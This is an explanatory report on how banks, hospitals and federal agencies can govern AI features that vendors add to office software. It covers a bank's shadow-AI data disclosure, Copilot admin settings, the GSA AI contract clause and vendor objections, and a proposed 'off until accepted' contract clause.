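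On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that an unauthorised AI application had been involved in handling customers' information. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, reported this to investors in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The exposed data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers, which criminals can use to open accounts in someone else's name.

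The company decided on 7 May that the incident was material, meaning important to investors, because of the amount and sensitivity of the data. It filed the report on 11 May, two working days later and within the SEC's limit of four. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the report as the first filing of its kind about unapproved AI.

The company did not disclose which application was involved, who used it and on what device, or how many customers were affected. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026) reproduces Wilson Sonsini's view that the user was "presumably" an employee. Without the application's name, outsiders can't tell whether its maker kept the data or trained a model on it.

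Banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The rule mainly covers incidents that disrupt a bank's operations, and CB Financial Services reported no disruption, so the deadline may not have applied. The company said it was in contact with regulators and was notifying customers as the law required.

The financial damage appears small so far. CB Financial Services expected no material effect on its results, and it earned $4.3 million in the quarter of the incident, according to Associated Press' *CB Financial Services* (2026). *Community Bank Privacy Incident* shows that lawyers were looking for affected customers for a possible class action. A lawsuit or penalty could still add costs long after that quarter.

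The April model guidance would have done little to prevent this, even if it had covered generative AI. The company had $1.58 billion in assets, according to Quartr's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), about a twentieth of the size the guidance mainly addresses. The problem was also where the data went, regardless of how good the AI's answers were, so the relevant rules were those on safeguarding customers' data.

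The application also didn't arrive through a vendor's update, as far as the company has disclosed. The case gives some support to the vendors' argument that approved assistants keep staff away from unapproved ones, but the filing doesn't explain why the person used this application.

### Turning a default into a recorded decision

*Copilot Admin Toggles* is an open guide to Copilot settings for financial firms. It is one practitioner's proposal, without regulatory backing, and carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. For each setting, it lists Microsoft's default and three recommendations: a minimum, a best practice for most financial firms, and a stricter option for high-risk uses.

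| Setting | Default, as of April 2026 | Minimum | Most firms | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | On in most commercial tenants; off in the UK, EU and EFTA | Review and document a decision | Approved users or groups only | Off unless the firm approves a documented exception |
| Web search | On | Off | Off, with documented exceptions | Off |
| Agent Mode | On for all users | Review | Review | Review or off |
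| Retention of Copilot Pages and Notebooks | Not automatic | On | On | On |

If the broker saves the call summary in Copilot Pages or Notebooks, where users can keep and edit Copilot's answers, the firm's retention policy may not cover it until an administrator extends the policy. Preserving the summary for a lawsuit takes further manual work. A firm could therefore retain every email correctly and still lose a call summary that an email was based on.

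The guide is less helpful on Agent Mode because its recommendation, "Review," requires a decision without suggesting what a firm should decide. A firm could add its own rule, such as requiring a second person to approve any agent edits to customer statements.

To test the guide on the Claude setting, imagine a brokerage firm in New York with a subsidiary in London that has its own tenant. For New York, the firm might write this record:

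- **Change:** Microsoft turned Claude on by default on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic began processing data as a subprocessor.
- **Decision:** Claude is on for the research department and off for staff who handle customers' accounts.
- **Reason:** Research staff work mainly with public documents, and the firm has not finished reviewing Anthropic as a vendor.
- **Approval:** The head of compliance, with a date and a picture of the setting.
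- **Next review:** In a month, or sooner if Microsoft sends a notice about Anthropic.

This record works well for New York. An examiner could use it to see what the vendor changed, what the firm decided and who was responsible, and an administrator could compare it with the live setting.

The guide lists Claude as off by default in the UK, so a compliance officer could write "off, no action needed" for the London office. That would be correct until 9 December, when the default changes. After that, the firm would have a signed record listing Claude as off while its London staff were using it.

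The guide recommends checking the settings and the Message center every month. A check on 1 December would have found the notice with eight days to spare. A simpler safeguard, similar to GitHub's banner about unconfigured policies, is to add a line to the record showing whether the firm saved the setting itself or only inherited the vendor's default. If the London entry read "inherited", the compliance officer would know to select "No users" and save it, even though Claude was already off.

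## Purchasing contracts when the product changes later

A brokerage firm that records every Copilot setting is still reacting to changes its vendor has already decided on. A purchasing contract could set rules for those changes in advance. But a buyer usually reviews a product once, before signing, and the vendor then adds functions under the same contract for years. In 2026 the US government wrote purchasing terms that address part of this problem, and software vendors publicly objected.

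### What a customer has without negotiating

A Copilot customer that accepts the standard contract gets about 30 days' notice of major changes, and possibly less for AI features. The customer can refuse a change only if there is a setting for it, as there is for Claude. European law adds a right to object to new subprocessors.

A vendor's promises can also be short-lived. Microsoft's promise to honour opt-outs from Copilot in SharePoint was due to expire within six months. A customer with the same promise in a signed contract could have enforced it.

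A 30-day notice period can also end before a hospital has decided whether to accept a change. Suppose a hospital's AI committee meets every 30 days and needs papers ten days before each meeting. A notice that arrives just before the deadline for papers waits ten days for a decision, and one that arrives just after it waits 40. If notices arrive at random, a third of them will wait more than 30 days. If staff also need ten days to write the paper, two thirds will. Before accepting a vendor's notice period, a hospital should work out its own figure from the dates on its last few approvals.

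The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals and US regulators' guidance for banks both address the customer, so the vendor owes nothing extra unless the contract requires it. The hospital guidance concentrates on how hospitals govern and monitor AI. Banking regulators also expect banks to check a vendor before signing, so a bank is more likely to think about later features while it can still negotiate.

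### Notice of new features under M-25-22

The White House budget office set the main rules for federal purchases of AI in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies instructions on what to put in their contracts. The rules cover AI built into other software but exclude common commercial products, such as word processors, that happen to include AI.

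An agency decides whether this exclusion covers a product by considering whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A common word processor that uses AI to correct spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI would not.

This test depends on whether the product has substantial non-AI uses, regardless of how much its AI can do. Word still has such uses after it gains an agent that rewrites whole documents, so an update like that may never bring it under the memo. A paid Copilot licence is easier to classify because the agency is paying for AI. Copilot Chat is harder because it can arrive inside office software that an agency bought for other reasons.

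The memo sets some strong terms for the products it does cover. The contract must let the agency test the AI regularly. The agency must use its own data for its independent tests, the vendor should not be able to see that data, and the vendor must allow enough access and time. A hospital that replays acted consultations to a new version of its note-writing software would need much the same right to test.

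The memo's provisions on new functions are much weaker. Agencies "should consider, where relevant, requiring vendors to provide a notification" before adding AI features, so an agency that considers this and decides against it has complied. The sentence begins "As required by Section 3(g)", but that section is about a shared library of purchasing advice and doesn't require notice. The memo also encourages but doesn't require agencies to make vendors either meet performance standards before releasing a new version or restore the old version if the new one falls short.

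The memo applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025. Its terms apply to earlier contracts only when the agency renews or extends them.

### The GSA clause, from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through. It published its first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) went well beyond the budget office's memo in its terms on later product changes. It required a vendor to give 30 days' notice before bringing in a new company to provide or run the AI, about as much notice as Microsoft gave most customers before it switched on Claude.

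The draft also required the vendor to make a "reasonable effort" to let the agency use the old and new models side by side before the old one was withdrawn, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. This is more useful than notice alone, because the agency can give both models the same task and compare the answers. But the agency and vendor could agree to change these terms for a particular order.

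Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June. The new draft focused on large language models, the kind of text-generating AI behind Copilot. It also required agencies to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The important term for new features was 30 days' written notice before any planned material change affecting the service. This could have covered an agent added to an existing product, since it was not limited to new models or new companies.

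GSA announced the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its usual purchasing rules before formal rulemaking is finished. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause will stay in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule. Purchasing officials can add it to existing contracts but don't have to.

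| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI in office software | Excluded for common commercial products | Included if the language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Replacement of a model | 30 or 15 days of side-by-side access, if reasonable effort allows | Notice of model changes, with access to the successor |
| A change that makes the AI less safe or accurate | Vendor reports it within seven days | Vendor reports it within seven days |
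| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing the AI | Reasonable costs, if it broke the rules on unbiased AI | At most 25% of the order, after termination for cause |

In the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) describes the final clause's terms on replacement models and notes that agencies can run their own tests. The right to suspend use at any time may matter more when an agent arrives without warning, because an agency that finds one working on patients' files can tell the vendor to stop without first proving that the agent performs badly.

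The biggest improvement for office software is in the clause's scope, which expressly includes document and productivity tools. Law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes two cases in which the clause doesn't apply: when the contractor uses the AI only in its own internal systems, and when the government neither requires nor uses the product's AI and doesn't let it process government data.

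An update after signing could change whether the clause applies. Suppose a federal clinic buys a document tool and nobody there uses its AI, so the clause has no effect. A year later the vendor turns on an agent by default, and a nurse asks it to summarise a patient's letter. The government is now using the AI, which has processed government data. The clinic could argue that the clause applies from that moment, while the vendor could reply that the parties settled the question when they signed. Agencies could prevent this dispute by stating in the order that the clause covers AI functions added later.

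The clause also takes priority over a vendor's terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. When a new function comes with its own terms, a receptionist who clicks "accept" can't sign away the agency's protections.

The seven-day report offers limited protection. In the March draft, the seven days began when the vendor identified a harmful change, so a vendor could comply after the change had reached users. The final clause covers changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make the output worse. An agent that edits spreadsheets accurately may do none of these things, even if the hospital has never allowed software to edit its spreadsheets. An agency could argue that letting software act without asking reduces the "behavioral constraints" mentioned in the clause, but the vendor would probably disagree.

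### The vendors' case against advance notice

The fullest objections to the June draft came from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Zoom. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) makes three points against 30 days' notice. Vendors update cloud software continuously, and writing to every purchasing official about every material change would be impractical. Vendors would in effect have to build a separate product for the government. Vendors also have to fix security holes as soon as they find them, and waiting 30 days would leave government systems exposed.

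The security point is right, and BSA reasonably asked GSA to let vendors install emergency fixes immediately and tell the customer promptly afterwards. Hospitals should want this too, because attackers can exploit a flaw while the fix waits for the AI committee's review.

BSA's other proposals would weaken the notice considerably. It wanted "material change" to cover only changes that harm security, functions the customer relies on or the handling of data, and to exclude routine feature updates. Vendors could then treat adding an editing agent to Word as routine, because existing functions would still work. BSA also asked that ordinary release notes count as notice, but a customer relying on Microsoft's release notes in autumn 2026 would have missed some of the largest changes to Copilot.

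Microsoft already runs government clouds with different defaults, including one where Copilot's web search is off. This weakens the objection about a separate government product, at least for the largest vendors. Running these clouds costs money, and a smaller vendor may not be able to do the same.

BSA also argued that a company selling software built on someone else's model can't force the model's developer to accept government terms. This is a serious problem for smaller sellers. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that small businesses using a commercial AI platform could struggle to keep up with the draft's requirements for managing changes when the platform's vendor updates it often. A seller can't give its customer 30 days' notice of a change if the vendor gives the seller less notice than that.

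GSA partly accommodated vendors in the final clause. It limited the duties that contractors must pass on to subcontractors that handle government data, and required contractors to use "best efforts" when vetting those subcontractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

Much of the public argument was about a different part of the clause, which in earlier drafts required AI to be free of ideological bias. Vendors and civil liberties groups criticised that language, and GSA removed most of it. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of those groups, told Will that the final terms were a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said the terms had improved in many ways but that some of them could still keep technology companies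 out of government work.

### A clause for AI features that arrive later

Private buyers can borrow from the GSA clause, as Zava suggests, but a hospital or law firm needs a clause that deals more directly with new functions. The draft below is in plain language, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the rest of the contract.

1. **Notice.** The vendor writes to a named person at the customer at least 30 days before adding an AI function that reads data the product did not read before, acts for the user in a new way, or sends data to another company. The notice explains what the function does, who receives the data and how to turn it off.
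2. **Off until accepted.** The function stays off until the customer accepts it in writing or turns it on. Silence does not count as acceptance. If the vendor retires the setting that keeps a function off, it first provides another that does the same job.
3. **Test access.** The customer can try a new function, or a new model behind an existing one, on its own test data for 30 days. During that time the vendor keeps the old version running for everyone else at the customer.
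4. **Data terms.** The contract's terms on privacy, confidentiality and security apply to the new function from its first day, including any business associate agreement. A function they do not cover stays off.
5. **Exit.** If the vendor breaks these terms, the customer can cancel the AI function or the whole product without a penalty. The vendor refunds fees paid in advance, lets the customer export its data in a standard format, and then deletes its copies.

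The vendor may install urgent security fixes at any time. It tells the customer promptly afterwards and does not use the fix to turn on a new function.

**The strongest objection to the notice term is the work it would create.** Microsoft made 11 changes in five weeks that altered access to data or what the software could do, though not all of them involved AI. At that pace, a broad reading of the term could produce more than 100 notices a year for each customer, which vendor staff would have to write and hospital staff would have to read. A vendor could reasonably offer one feed for all its customers instead of individual letters. The hospital should accept if the feed includes every change that meets the definition and the named person gets an alert for each one.

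**Vendors will object to "off until accepted" because it multiplies versions of the product.** Ten functions that each customer can turn on or off separately produce 1,024 combinations, too many for vendors to test, and a fault might appear in only one of them. Yet BSA, when arguing for a wider exemption from the clause, gave the example of a work management product whose AI features can be disabled without affecting the main work under the contract. The vendor of such a product can keep one version of the software and give customers a switch. The objection is stronger when a new function replaces an old one, because the vendor then has to keep maintaining the old one for customers who refuse the new one.

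A term that keeps a new function off until the customer decides whether to use it is more valuable to the customer than a longer notice period. In the committee example, a third of notices expired before anyone could decide. If the function stays off, a late decision only delays its use.

It also resolves most of the concern about security fixes. When a vendor combines a fix with a new agent in one update, the customer can install the update straight away and leave the agent off. The vendor's objection holds only if the fix can't work without the agent. In that case the vendor should explain why, and the customer may have to accept the agent or stop using the product.

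**Test access is expensive when the model itself changes.** The vendor has to keep two models running, and the older one may need computing capacity that the vendor wants for the new one. Giving every customer 30 days would also stop a vendor from quickly replacing a model that makes dangerous mistakes. A fair compromise would follow the March draft, with 30 days for major changes and 15 for minor ones, and let the vendor withdraw a harmful model early. Testing a new function that the customer can leave off should cost much less, because the vendor has no old version to maintain.

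**A vendor's best argument on data terms is that it can't bind the company that made the model.** Anthropic, for example, may insist on keeping data from its most advanced models regardless of what Microsoft's customers have agreed to. But the draft only requires the vendor to keep the function off for a customer whose terms don't cover it, as Microsoft already does with those models.

**Exit rights make a vendor's income less predictable.** A customer that regrets its purchase could use a minor missed notice as an excuse to leave, so the contract could give the vendor a short time to fix a breach, much as GSA's June draft did. BSA also points out that customers may not be able to move a whole cloud product to a competitor in working order, so the draft asks only for the customer's data.

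Hospitals rarely change record vendors, so they may seldom use a right to cancel the whole product. A threat to cancel one AI function and keep the record system is more believable. The contract should therefore list separate prices for AI functions where possible, so that a hospital gets some money back when it refuses one.

### What a small clinic or firm can get

A clinic with six doctors can't expect Microsoft to sign a contract the clinic has redrafted. Zava similarly notes that private buyers who borrow from GSA don't have its bargaining power. A small buyer should ask for things the vendor can provide without negotiating special terms.

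The most useful request is written confirmation of what the existing contract covers. An American clinic can ask whether its business associate agreement applies to every AI function turned on in its account, including any the vendor adds later. HIPAA requires the agreement, so the vendor can't easily dismiss the question as a request for a special favour. If the vendor says no or won't answer, the clinic should turn off the functions in doubt where it can.

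The clinic can also ask for a list of AI functions it can turn off, and whether turning them off affects the rest of the product. BSA's example suggests that some vendors can answer easily. The clinic should save the list with the date and a screenshot of its settings, then compare them with the live product every few months. This takes an hour or so and gives the clinic evidence if a function appears that was not there when it signed.

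Small customers might also get some of the terms GSA obtained. Vendors told GSA that they don't want to maintain a separate government product, so a company that builds a change-notice system for federal agencies may find it cheaper to offer the same system to everyone. A clinic or law firm can ask whether the vendor sells under the GSA clause and which of its commitments it extends to private customers. Larger vendors could still restrict those commitments to their government clouds.

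A smaller software company that needs the business may agree to the whole draft clause. But if it builds on a large AI platform, it may learn about changes to that platform no earlier than its customers do. A law firm should ask the company which platform it uses, how it hears about changes, and whether it can turn off a new function before that function receives clients' documents.

Small customers have the most influence just before a renewal. A one-year contract comes up for renewal more often than a three-year one, though they may pay more for it. Clinics that use the same record vendor could send it a joint list of requests. If the vendor will agree to only one of the five terms, the clinics should ask for "off until accepted", because few of them have a committee that could decide within 30 days.
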